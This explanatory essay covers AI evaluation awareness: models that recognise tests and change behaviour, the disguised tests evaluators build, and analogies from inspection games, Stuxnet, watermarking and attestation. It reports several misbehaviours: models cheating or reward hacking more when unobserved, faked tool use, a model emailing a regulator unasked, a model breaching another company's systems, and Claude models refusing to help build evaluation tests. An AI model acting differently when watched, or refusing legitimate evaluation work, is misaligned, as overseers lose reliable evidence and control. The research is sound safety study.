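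For later models, Anthropic had a judge model score each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the activations indicate a test and the judge connects this to a concrete choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the shares that Anthropic reported in November 2026:

| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
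|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The 29% for Mythos Preview doesn't belong in this series, because it counts transcripts where the model considered that it might be in a test, whether or not this led to a choice. The figures in the table probably understate how often the models recognised a test, because a transcript where the model clearly recognised one but didn't act on it scores at most 5.

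The judge infers from reading the material that recognising a test influenced the model's choice, and that choice could be better or worse than the one the model would otherwise have made. The 43% therefore can't be read as the share of audits in which the model behaved better because it recognised a test. As cheema complains, Anthropic's report gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction.

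### Changing the signal and watching the behaviour

To find out whether recognition affects behaviour, researchers can alter it and keep the task the same. Abdelnabi and Salem did this in four steps:

1. They wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests. The two requests in a pair differed only in whether they named a plausible website or organisation or an obviously invented one.
2. The judge model marked passages of reasoning that mentioned a test, and passages that dealt only with the task.
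3. The researchers trained a probe on the activations behind these passages. It classified between 93% and 95% of new passages correctly.
4. They edited the parts of the model most closely aligned with the probe, to strengthen or weaken the signal.

The edits changed how often QwQ's reasoning voiced awareness of being tested, from 18% originally to 1% after one edit and 58% after the other. The probe was trained on passages that talk about testing, so it may partly have picked up the words themselves. Suppressing those words would not necessarily suppress any underlying awareness.

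At first the researchers found no significant change in how often the models carried out harmful requests. They suspected that long, partly compliant answers were too hard to judge. They therefore wrote 150 new pairs that asked the models to use a software tool for a harmful task, such as forging a university transcript, and counted how often the models used the tool.

| Model | Institution named | Unedited | Signal weakened | Signal strengthened |
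|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | real | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| QwQ | invented | 69.7% | 53.0% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3 | real | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3 | invented | 37.5% | 68.0% | 42.2% |
| Distill-Qwen | real | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |
| Distill-Qwen | invented | 20.8% | 15.4% | 40.2% |

The unedited models complied nearly twice as often when the institution was invented. This is the most reliable result in the table because it doesn't depend on a probe or an edit. A test that used obviously fake names would have made all three models look more dangerous than one that used realistic names.

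In QwQ and Distill-Qwen, strengthening the signal increased harmful compliance and weakening it reduced it. This is consistent with the models treating tests as having no consequences. Some of the differences are small, though, such as Distill-Qwen's fall from 12.0% to 9.4%, which is about four requests out of 150.

Qwen3 complied twice as often with the signal weakened, which suggests that recognising tests had made it comply less. Abdelnabi and Salem draw this conclusion and warn that models can hide their worst behaviour in safety audits. If so, strengthening the signal should have reduced compliance or left it unchanged, but it rose slightly. The weakening edit may have damaged something else, such as the model's general tendency to refuse. Edits that weakened the signal could be up to five times as large as edits that strengthened it, and the table compares them only with the unedited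 model. An equally large edit in an unrelated direction would show how much of the effect came from disturbing the model in any way.

Anthropic's experiments also gave different results for different models. When its researchers suppressed the signal in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model showed misaligned behaviour more often. The same technique made a later Claude model mention tests less often but had little effect on its behaviour.

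### The newest models

Anthropic's summary of its tests of Sonnet 5 illustrates why the three claims need separate evidence. Anthropic found that the model often mentioned tests and that tests could largely be distinguished from real use by its activations, but that the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment with a less reassuring result. Fable 5.2, the November 2026 version, had an obvious opportunity to cheat on a task. In some runs, the prompt opened with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% of runs with it. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it.

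Fable 5.2 probably recognised some of the tests even without the line. If the line has the same effect as the model's own recognition, the difference between 34% and 7% therefore understates the effect of recognition. For example, if the model recognised the test in 40% of the runs without the line and cheated in 7% of those, it must have cheated in 52% of the other runs to reach 34% overall. But the line could also work partly as a reminder to follow the rules, in which case the figures overstate the effect of recognition.

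Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across all of peralice's traps, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. It still exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task that wasn't designed as a trap. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test would show this pattern, but the evidence includes only one ordinary task for comparison, and peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative.

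Models' remarks about being tested seem to be a poor guide to whether they behave differently in tests. *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k* describes about 32,000 runs on six models. Whether a prompt looked like a test or like ordinary use predicted changes in refusals more reliably than remarks about testing in the models' reasoning did. The results are correlations, so something else about the prompts may have caused the changes.

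### What good conduct in a recognised test shows

A model that recognises a test and behaves well may behave just as well outside tests. Anthropic's September list includes transcripts where the model's activations indicated that it recognised a test, though its text never mentioned one, and it behaved well. The list also includes cases where the model seemed to recognise a test of whether it would refuse but complied anyway, and there recognition made the result look worse.

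Anthropic also checked whether Mythos 5.1 was deliberately underperforming in tests of dangerous capabilities. A grading model scored 800 transcripts for signs of this, and no transcript scored above 1 out of 10. Some of the transcripts came from a version of the model without its usual training to refuse. The check covered only the text, so it would miss underperformance that left no signs in it.

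An evaluator learns less from good behaviour in a test the model recognises than in one it doesn't, but good behaviour in a recognised test isn't evidence of bad behaviour elsewhere. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to be safe everywhere or safe only when it recognises a test. If the model recognises every test, it will pass them all in either case, so the odds stay even however many it passes. If it recognises only half the tests, and a model that is safe only in recognised tests would fail one in five of the others, such a model has a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, chance of passing ten in a row. Ten passes would then shift the odds to almost three to one in favour of the model being safe everywhere.

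Anthropic decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of extreme scenarios because the model often mentioned that they were tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). The scenarios were variations on only three stories, so Anthropic expected that the model also recognised the tests when it didn't say so. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, METR answered "Uncertain" when rating the claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals, and its main concern was evaluation awareness.

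### Learned recognition and a written rule

Volkswagen's rule was a specific piece of code, so researchers could search for it and trace its effects. A model's ability to recognise tests is spread across a great many numbers, and nobody has a list of the cues it uses. A probe finds a pattern that correlates with tests, but the model may also use patterns that the probe misses.

Developers also can't turn off a model's evaluation awareness as simply as Volkswagen could turn off its rule, by changing a few constants. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a small training run designed to reduce scheming. Before training began, the team removed every example that showed evaluation awareness, but awareness still rose during training. The speaker expects this to happen by default wherever developers use reinforcement learning, which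 rewards a model for successful results. One training run can't establish that, but Anthropic reported a similar rise while training Claude Opus 4.5.

The written rule existed to pass the test, so it predictably made the car cleaner in the laboratory. Nobody designs a model's learned recognition of tests to change its behaviour in a particular direction, and in the experiments it has made behaviour both better and worse. An evaluator therefore can't correct for it by assuming that a model always behaves worse outside the test.

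Unlike the regulators who first tested the cars, AI researchers with access to a model's activations can weaken the signal and run the same test again, even without knowing which cues produced it. But they have to repeat the measurement for every new model, because the line that cut Fable 5.2's cheating by about four-fifths hardly affected Fable 5.1's.

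## Can a test be made to look like ordinary use?

If a system behaves well only when it recognises a test, one remedy is to hide the tests among ordinary tasks. Regulators took a step in this direction when they began testing vehicle emissions on the road. The number of hidden tests an evaluator needs depends heavily on how many of them the system still recognises.

### The arithmetic of spot checks

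Suppose a system misbehaves in a fraction c of its tasks, and an inspector examines n tasks chosen at random. The chance that at least one check catches it is

P = 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

If the system misbehaves in 1% of tasks, 300 checks have a 95% chance of catching it. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance takes about 3/c checks, where c is the fraction of tasks in which the system misbehaves. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to AI models. A sample of 100,000 replies has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a behaviour that occurs in 0.003% of replies.

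Now suppose the system recognises a share h of the checks and behaves well in those. Its rate of misbehaviour in checks falls to c × (1 − h), and the inspector's chance becomes

P = 1 − (1 − c × (1 − h))ⁿ

For a system that misbehaves in 1% of its ordinary tasks, this gives:

| Share of checks recognised | Chance that 300 checks catch it | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | about 300 |
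| 50% | 78% | about 600 |
| 90% | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 99% | 3% | about 30,000 |

Reducing the share of checks that the system recognises from 99% to 90% helps as much as running ten times as many checks. If the system recognises every check, no number of checks is enough. The inspector can't tell from the results alone how often the system recognises checks.

### Checks hidden in the work

An inspector can prevent a system from recognizing a test by choosing which tasks to check only after the system has finished them. Volunteer computing projects such as SETI@home, which split a huge calculation among strangers' computers, could check work this way. But Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues point out in *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation* (2008) that for many tasks, verifying an answer takes as much work as producing it, so a project can realistically repeat only a sample.

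Golle and Mironov (2001), in *Uncheatable Distributed Computations*, looked for a more efficient way to catch participants who claim payment for work they haven't done. Their method suits searches in which each participant applies a function to a range of inputs and reports any that produce a target output. The function is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. Before handing out the work, the supervisor picks a few secret inputs from the range, computes their outputs and adds these outputs, called ringers, to the list of targets.

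A participant that searches only half the range has about a one in a thousand chance of finding all ten ringers, or (½)¹⁰. It also cannot skip only the ringers, because a target output gives no clue to the input that produced it. But the participant must not know how many ringers there are, or it could stop after finding the last one.

The mathematics of the function keeps a ringer disguised, but nothing guarantees that an invented conversation with an AI model will pass as real, since any detail might reveal that it is a test.

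### Why inspectors randomise

The spot-check formula assumes a fixed rate of misbehaviour, but inspection games do not. In these mathematical models, an inspector with limited resources checks someone who may gain by breaking the rules. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces them to studies of arms control in the 1960s.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, works through the example of ticket inspections on public transport. Say the fare is €3, the fine is €60 and each inspection costs the company €1.50. If the company never checks, passengers stop paying. If it checks everyone, everyone pays, and the inspectors bring in no fines to cover their cost. Neither policy is stable, so the company has to check at random, with a probability p that makes paying and dodging cost the same on average:

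p × fine = fare, so p = 3/60 = 5%

By the same reasoning, the share of passengers who dodge settles where the fines just cover the inspections, at 1.50/60, or 2.5%.

Munich's real figures roughly fitted the formula for p, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. Avenhaus attributed this partly to habitual fare-dodgers, who often recognised the inspectors in time. If dodgers escape 90% of checks this way, the average fine per trip falls from €3 to 30 cents, and the company would have to check half of all passengers to make dodging unprofitable again. If they escape more than 95%, even checking everyone would not be enough.

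This theory of deterrence applies to an AI model only to the extent that the model's behaviour responds to the chance of being caught, which can't be assumed. The case for random selection doesn't depend on this, because training can fit a model to a fixed set of checks even if the model doesn't weigh risks and benefits as a fare-dodger does.

### Replaying real conversations

Checking finished work comes too late for a developer that has to decide whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), published in June, presents a method that turns past use into tests. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls it Deployment Simulation. It has five steps:

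1. The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with an existing model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Another model grades the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies serves as the forecast for the new model.
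5. After the release, the team grades real conversations in the same way and compares the results with the forecast.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, held between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and false statements about using tools. They compared the method with OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" tests, which consist of real prompts that had provoked misbehaviour before and cover only nine of the 20 kinds.

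When the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases (92%), while the older Challenging Prompts tests did so in 7 (54%). Three of the older tests' six misses concerned extremist content, which the prompts never elicited from any of the models, so they predicted no change. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. The simulation is probably the better guide to direction, but its lead is smaller than the 92% and 54% figures suggest.

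The simulation was much harder to recognize as a test. The team measured this on GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked the model whether a conversation was a test or real use, searched its reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and searched for any reasoning about oversight, which OpenAI calls metagaming.

| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
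|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a public programming test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

By the first measure, GPT-5.2 classified the scheming tests as tests about 95 percentage points more often than it did real conversations. It classified the simulated conversations as tests slightly less often than real ones, so even a model that behaved very differently when it recognized a test would have little opportunity to do so in the simulation.

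In this comparison, however, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. When a developer uses the method before a release, the earlier replies come from an older model. The new model might detect the difference in style, a possibility the comparison didn't test.

### Where the forecasts fell short

Overall, the simulation did not beat the simplest forecast, which is that a new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. It was more accurate on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But a developer can't know before the release which rates will change, and selecting those behaviours afterwards is bound to make a forecast of no change look bad.

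The simulation's advantage over Challenging Prompts in estimating exact rates is also uncertain. OpenAI registered its first forecasts before it released GPT-5.4, then improved the method and replaced them after the release. Nobody on the team had seen the outcomes at that point. After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected an error that had made Challenging Prompts look worse than they were. With the error corrected, the simulation's estimates were closer to the actual rates for six of nine behaviours, but Williams and colleagues caution against treating that result as confirmation.

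The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. GPT-5.2 did this in 11 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast that the rate would fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2, so OpenAI would have been more accurate if it had assumed no change.

To find the cause, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations to GPT-5.4. This should have reproduced the real rates, but the largest errors appeared there too, so most of the error came from differences between the replay system and the real product. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was the software it used to generate replies, which it has since changed. The method's best success also involved calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The automated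 audit would have found it before that model's release, but OpenAI ran the audit only afterward.

Tool calls are harder to replay than conversations. An AI agent working on software may make hundreds of them, and the results depend on files, networks and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (simonw, 2026) recounts how a model under evaluation breached some of another company's systems in July 2026.

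OpenAI had a second model simulate tool responses, and tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which its employees had used a coding agent. It gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. Guessing would give 50%. The original session helps less when the new model takes a different path from the old one, which is when a forecast would be most useful.

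Rare events are a more basic limit. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. By the spot-check formula, a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, and a 95% chance would require a sample of 30 million. A service that handled a billion conversations a month would produce about 100 of these failures in that time. Evaluators can oversample the kinds of conversation where failures seem likely and then correct for the bias, but only if they know which kinds those are. Conversations recorded before a feature existed will not show the failures that feature makes possible.

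### A version for outsiders

Only the developer has its users' recent conversations. Sheahan and Carroll tested whether outsiders could use the method by replaying about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors had received free access to ChatGPT and explicitly agreed to publication.

Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful for a rough comparison of chatbots, but for six behaviours involving tools and longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it is little help with the agents that evaluators most need to understand.

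### Why dangerous situations are hard to disguise

Replayed conversations contain few chances to do serious harm, so evaluators also have to invent situations. Many use Petri, an open-source program in which one AI model plays the user and simulates the tools for the model under test.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by Britain's AI Security Institute to make such tests realistic. The team built an imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and gave it ordinary tasks from the institute's own use of the product. Claude models then had to say which of two transcripts came from a test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. When the tasks offered a chance to sabotage safety research, all the models could tell the tests from real use. Their explanations often mentioned how sensitive and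 high-stakes the situation was.

Even if every detail of a test were perfect, a model could infer that it was probably being tested if the situation arose more often in tests than in real use. Suppose a model has ten million real conversations, ten of which offer a chance to sabotage research unnoticed, and 1,000 test conversations, 500 of which do. Then 500 of the 510 conversations that offer this chance, or 98%, are tests.

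The test can still be informative if the model would be just as suspicious in the ten real cases. Souly and colleagues similarly point out that if tests and real use contained the same mix of tasks, the tasks themselves would arouse the same suspicion in both. But the mix differs and can change. If companies make sensitive research an ordinary task for agents, good behaviour in the earlier tests may no longer be a guide to behaviour in real use.

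Newer models also seem to notice flaws in the imitation itself. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the simulator draft several versions of each action. A copy of the model under test criticised the drafts, the simulator revised them, and the copy picked the most realistic one. Afterwards, the model compared whole test transcripts with real ones. If it could not tell them apart, it would rate the test transcript as more realistic half the time.

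| Model under test | Ordinary Petri test rated more realistic | After criticism and revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

All four results are still far below 50%. Dangerous subject matter explains only part of the shortfall. When the team recreated 50 real coding sessions, task for task, the best single technique scored below 20% with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The British institute's best detector, an earlier model, would have scored about 38% on this scale. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different tools and transcripts, but it suggests that a disguise that works on one generation of models may not work on the next.

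Tests look more like ordinary use when they are built from real materials. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) gave the simulator real system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), tool definitions and code. In tests for reward hacking, the share rated more realistic rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, while the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. Realism did affect behaviour in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025), which rewrote test prompts to look more like real use. Models then refused more often, and Claude Opus 4.1 was less deceptive.

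Making a test more realistic can also weaken it. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' experiments, revising the tests moved them away from the scenarios they were meant to create, most of all for GPT-5.5. In the original tests, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It did so when it found documented wrongdoing, was bluntly told to stand down and could not reach a human. The revised tests never combined these conditions, so the behaviour disappeared from the results. They did show that Sonnet 4.6 went along with harmful requests that arrived gradually within routine work, though it had refused blunter versions.

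The technique also lets the monitored system influence its own test, since a copy of the model criticises the drafts and chooses among them. The copy could in principle steer the test towards something harmless. The team saw no sign of this and expects it would be noticeable in current models, but did not investigate it. A different model could act as critic, and with GPT-5.5 this substitution kept the tests closer to their scenarios.

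If a model can still tell that it is being tested, evaluators can try to suppress that recognition inside the model. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* trained a model to behave differently under evaluation, then edited its activations so that it acted during a test as it would in real use. Because the difference had been trained in, the correct result was known in advance, which is not the case for an ordinary model.

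### The costs of testing in secret

Realistic tests need real conversations, in which people tell chatbots about their health, work and families. OpenAI used only conversations from ChatGPT users who allow their data to be used for improving models, removed identifying details automatically and published only totals. These steps reduce the risk to privacy but can't eliminate it, because an unusual story may identify someone even without a name.

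Protecting privacy also makes the evidence weaker. OpenAI left out temporary chats and business customers, so its forecasts may not hold for people who choose more privacy. Outsiders also can't repeat the work on the same data. Ahlqvist and colleagues had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Researchers had donated their coding sessions for internal use only, so the team could not publish them with its other materials. WildChat's explicit consent is a better model, but someone would have to collect newer conversations that include agents at work.

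Covert testing also means misleading the system, and some models object to helping with it. A researcher at the AI Security Institute asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to help alter transcripts so that models being tested would report that they were in real use. It refused at first, citing concerns about tricking models and about the integrity of evaluations, and agreed only after the researcher explained in writing why the work mattered. An early version of Opus 4.5 refused even then. These are isolated cases, but they show that developers who train models to value honesty may find them less willing to help build disguised tests.

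A more serious problem is that a model whose training data describe many tests disguised as emergencies could treat a real emergency as a test. Some models comply with harmful requests more often when they classify the situation as a test, so routinely mistaking real use for testing could make them less safe for ordinary users. Replaying real conversations carries less of this risk than inventing dramatic scenarios because the requests came from real users, even though nobody is waiting for the new answers.

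The developer does not have to keep the whole practice secret. Avenhaus and colleagues explain that in inspection games, the inspector can gain by announcing a strategy and committing to it. The company can let passengers know that it checks 5% of them, provided they can't predict which trips it will check. A developer could similarly tell its models and the public that it runs disguised tests, and keep only the individual tests secret. This would be more honest, and the model still could not rely on any particular conversation being unobserved. It would not help with situations that hardly ever occur outside tests, because the model could recognize the test from the situation.

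## Can a test signal be made hard to forge?

Disguising a test matters less if a system can give the right answer only when it is in the right condition. The question-and-answer watchdog is a weak version of this, because all of its answers fit in 64 bytes. Engineers have built stronger versions for plants under cyberattack, for remote devices, and for nuclear sites where the inspected operator owns the building. Most depend on a secret or a random number that the checked party cannot predict.

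### The recording at Natanz

Stuxnet was malicious software that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Small computers called industrial controllers read sensors and operated valves to protect the plant's thousands of fragile centrifuges from rising gas pressure. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) analysed an early version of Stuxnet that somebody had submitted to an antivirus website in 2007, when no antivirus company understood what it did.

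The software ran on the controllers. Before tampering with the valves, it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values, then replayed them in a loop while the pressure rose. The recording went to the operators' screens, the alarm routines and the controllers' own protection program, which kept running on false inputs.

Many accounts say the recording was used by a later version of Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, that changed the speed of the centrifuges. *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) is one of them, but Langner calls this the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. The later version instead suspended the controller's normal program for up to an hour, so the speed stored in the controller's memory stopped changing and any screen that read it would have shown the usual constant value. Langner adds that staff might have heard the centrifuges slow from 63,000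 revolutions per minute almost to a stop if they had taken off their ear protection.

### A secret signal in the controls

Alarm limits cannot expose a replay, because every value was genuine when the attacker recorded it. Real readings are noisy, so a check for exact repetition would have caught a 21-second loop, but it would miss a recording as long as the attack.

In 2009, Mo and Sinopoli proposed a defence now known as physical watermarking. The controller works out the best command, u*, and adds a small random amount, Δu, so that the plant receives

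u = u* + Δu

Live sensor readings show the plant's slight response to the current random amount, while a recording shows its response to earlier ones. In *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues compare the watermark to a nonce, a random number used to prove that a message is fresh.

Suppose a controller keeps a tank at a target temperature, and x is the tank's distance from the target in degrees. At each step,

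next x = 0.9x + u + noise

The sensor reports that the tank is 2 degrees too warm. The control rule, u* = −0.5x, gives −1. The controller adds a random amount, here +0.5, and sends −0.5. The predicted next reading is therefore 0.9 × 2 − 0.5 = 1.3. The residual is the difference between the actual reading and the predicted one. If the sensor readings are genuine, the residual contains only noise.

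Now suppose an attacker replays recorded readings from an earlier day, when the tank was also 2 degrees too warm but the random amount was −0.5. The next recorded value will be around 0.3, which gives a residual of about −1.

One such residual proves little, because ordinary noise can be that large. The controller therefore averages the squares of many residuals, which gives their variance. If the noise has a variance of 1 and the watermark a variance of 0.25, the residual variance is 1 for genuine readings and 1.5 for replayed ones. The replayed readings give a higher variance because the recording contains an old watermark (adding 0.25) and lacks the new one that the controller expects (adding another 0.25).

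| Readings | Residual variance without a watermark | Residual variance with a watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Live | 1 | 1 |
| Replayed | 1 | 1.5 |
| Invented by an attacker who knows the watermark | 1 | 1 |

If the controller sets its threshold so that genuine readings cause a false alarm in 1% of tests, a test on 200 readings has about a 96% chance of detecting the replay.

A malicious sensor could distort its reports without changing this variance, so Satchidanandan and Kumar add a second test. The controller repeats the calculation without allowing for the watermark and checks that the variance is now 1.25, the combined variance of the noise and the watermark. They prove that if a sensor passes both tests indefinitely, any distortion it adds has an average power of zero. The proof is for linear plants whose equations the controller knows. It also concerns a long-run average, which a single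 short burst of false readings doesn't change.

### The cost of the watermark

The watermark is a disturbance that the controller adds on purpose. By Satchidanandan and Kumar's formula, the variance of the tank's temperature is proportional to the noise and the watermark combined, so the watermark raises it by 25% in the example.

A watermark with a variance of 0.05 would raise it by only 5%. But a replay would then give a residual variance of 1.1, and the controller would need about 3,600 readings for the same reliability. At one reading per second, that takes an hour, compared with a little over three minutes for the stronger watermark.

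Weerakkody and colleagues simulated four connected water tanks with two pumps. To illustrate detecting a replay, they used a watermark that raised the control cost by 30%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Control cost combines deviations from the target with the effort of correcting them. Operators of a plant with tight tolerances might well reject a constant increase of that size as protection against a rare attack.

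Researchers have tried to reduce this drawback by adjusting the watermark's strength to the operating conditions. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) describes one such method and extends watermarking to machines that steer by camera. It uses a trained model instead of explicit equations to predict how the images should change in response to each command. The model's prediction errors add to the noise, which probably makes the watermark harder to find.

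### When the attacker can see the signal

A watermark can still expose an attacker who knows the plant's equations, the control rule and the watermark's strength, but only if its random values stay secret. *Revisiting a Watermark-based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber-Physical Attacks* (Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro, 2016) proves that the original detector cannot catch an attacker who knows the watermark signal Δu exactly. It proposes using several watermarks to make the signal harder to learn.

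Weerakkody and colleagues warn that even a secret watermark fails against some attackers who know the plant's equations. The attackers they consider may also interfere with the commands, whereas Satchidanandan and Kumar's theorem assumes that an honest actuator applies them. Weerakkody and colleagues propose attaching an extra subsystem whose behaviour keeps changing according to a secret seed. In simulation, this exposed an attacker who knew only the statistics of the changes, but not one who knew the changes themselves.

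A watermark would have been hard to keep secret from Stuxnet, whose malicious code ran on the controller and handled all its inputs and outputs. If the controller's own program had added a watermark and tested for it, the 21-second loop would have failed the test, since a recording cannot respond to new random values. But attackers who expected a watermark could have written code to read it. Because a system that generates its own test signal always has access to it, a safer design would use a separate device to generate the signal, apply it to the plant directly and read its own sensor.

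### Proving which software a device runs

Remote attestation tests whether a distant device is running the software it should, whereas watermarking tests whether readings are live. The IETF's *RFC 9334*, an internet standards document, defines three roles: an attester that produces evidence about itself, a verifier that judges the evidence, and a relying party that acts on the verdict. For example, a bank's computer might refuse to deal with a machine that isn't in a known good state.

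De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, describe the exchange for small devices such as electricity meters:

1. The verifier sends the device a new random number, called the challenge.
2. The device combines the challenge with the entire contents of its program memory and uses a secret key to compute a short code from them.
3. The device returns the code.
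4. The verifier, which has the key and a copy of the correct software, does the same calculation and compares the results.

In symbols,

H = MAC_K(challenge ‖ program memory)

where MAC stands for message authentication code, K is the key, and ‖ means that one follows the other. Changing a single bit of the program changes the code, and nobody can feasibly compute the right code without the key.

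The challenge has to be new each time. Otherwise, as *Remote Attestation* (2021) explains, an infected device could send an answer it had computed before the infection. A 16-byte challenge has about 3×10³⁸ possible values, too many for a device to store all the answers in advance.

The device's ordinary software must not be able to read the key. If it could, a modified program could keep a copy of the original, calculate the expected code from that copy and pass every check. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues build on a design in which the device tests itself using attestation code that its ordinary software cannot control. The attestation code sits in read-only memory, and only that code can use the key. A small hardware module monitors seven of the processor's signals and resets the chip immediately if anything breaks the rules.

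### Altered between measurements

Attestation shows the state of the software only at the moment of measurement. If a utility attests its electricity meters once a month, somebody could install software that reports false consumption and restore the original before each measurement. Every attestation would pass, although most of the readings would be false.

Random timing, which helped the inspectors in the previous section, doesn't solve the problem here. The malicious software can monitor the channel that carries the request to the device, so it can erase itself when the request arrives.

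De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues solve this by having protected hardware record when the program memory last changed. The device includes that time in its signed answer, and the verifier compares it with the last authorised update. If the utility updated a meter on 1 March and the meter reports a change on 14 March, someone has altered its program, even if the program is correct again when checked. For devices without a reliable clock, a second version links each change to the verifier's most recent challenge.

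*Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) explains that this also makes most checks faster, because the device can authenticate the short time record instead of its whole program memory. The method detects changes only to the stored program and does not prevent them. An attacker who makes an unaltered program misbehave while it runs leaves no trace in the record, so detecting such an attack requires other techniques.

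### Seals in nuclear plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It has more than 1,300 facilities and other locations under safeguards, and a core group of about 275 inspectors. The inspectors can't watch every container, so they leave seals and instruments in plants owned by the organisations they inspect.

The agency has used one type of metal seal since 1966. An inspector threads a wire through the container's hasp and secures the ends inside the seal. Later an inspector removes the seal and sends it to headquarters, where staff examine the random scratches on its inside surface. Since no two seals have the same scratches, an operator who opened the container and fitted a replacement would have to copy the original's scratches exactly. Inspectors verified about 27,900 seals of all kinds in 2021.

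Unlike basic attestation, a seal covers the whole period between two inspections. It serves the same purpose as the record of the last memory change. But it protects only the opening it closes, and it cannot show that the right material was in the container originally. It also doesn't raise an alarm, so if an operator breaks a metal seal, the agency learns of it only when someone next inspects the seal.

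### Signed measurements and shared instruments

Instruments that inspectors leave in a plant also have to send or store data, and IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) covers the security of that data alongside the measuring equipment. Data authentication uses the same kind of code as attestation. The instrument computes a code from each measurement and a secret key, and the inspector repeats the calculation to check that nobody has altered the value. Including the time in the calculation prevents the operator from submitting an old measurement as a new one, and numbering the measurements reveals any that are missing. The key has to be kept from the operator, so the instrument's housing also has to reveal any tampering.

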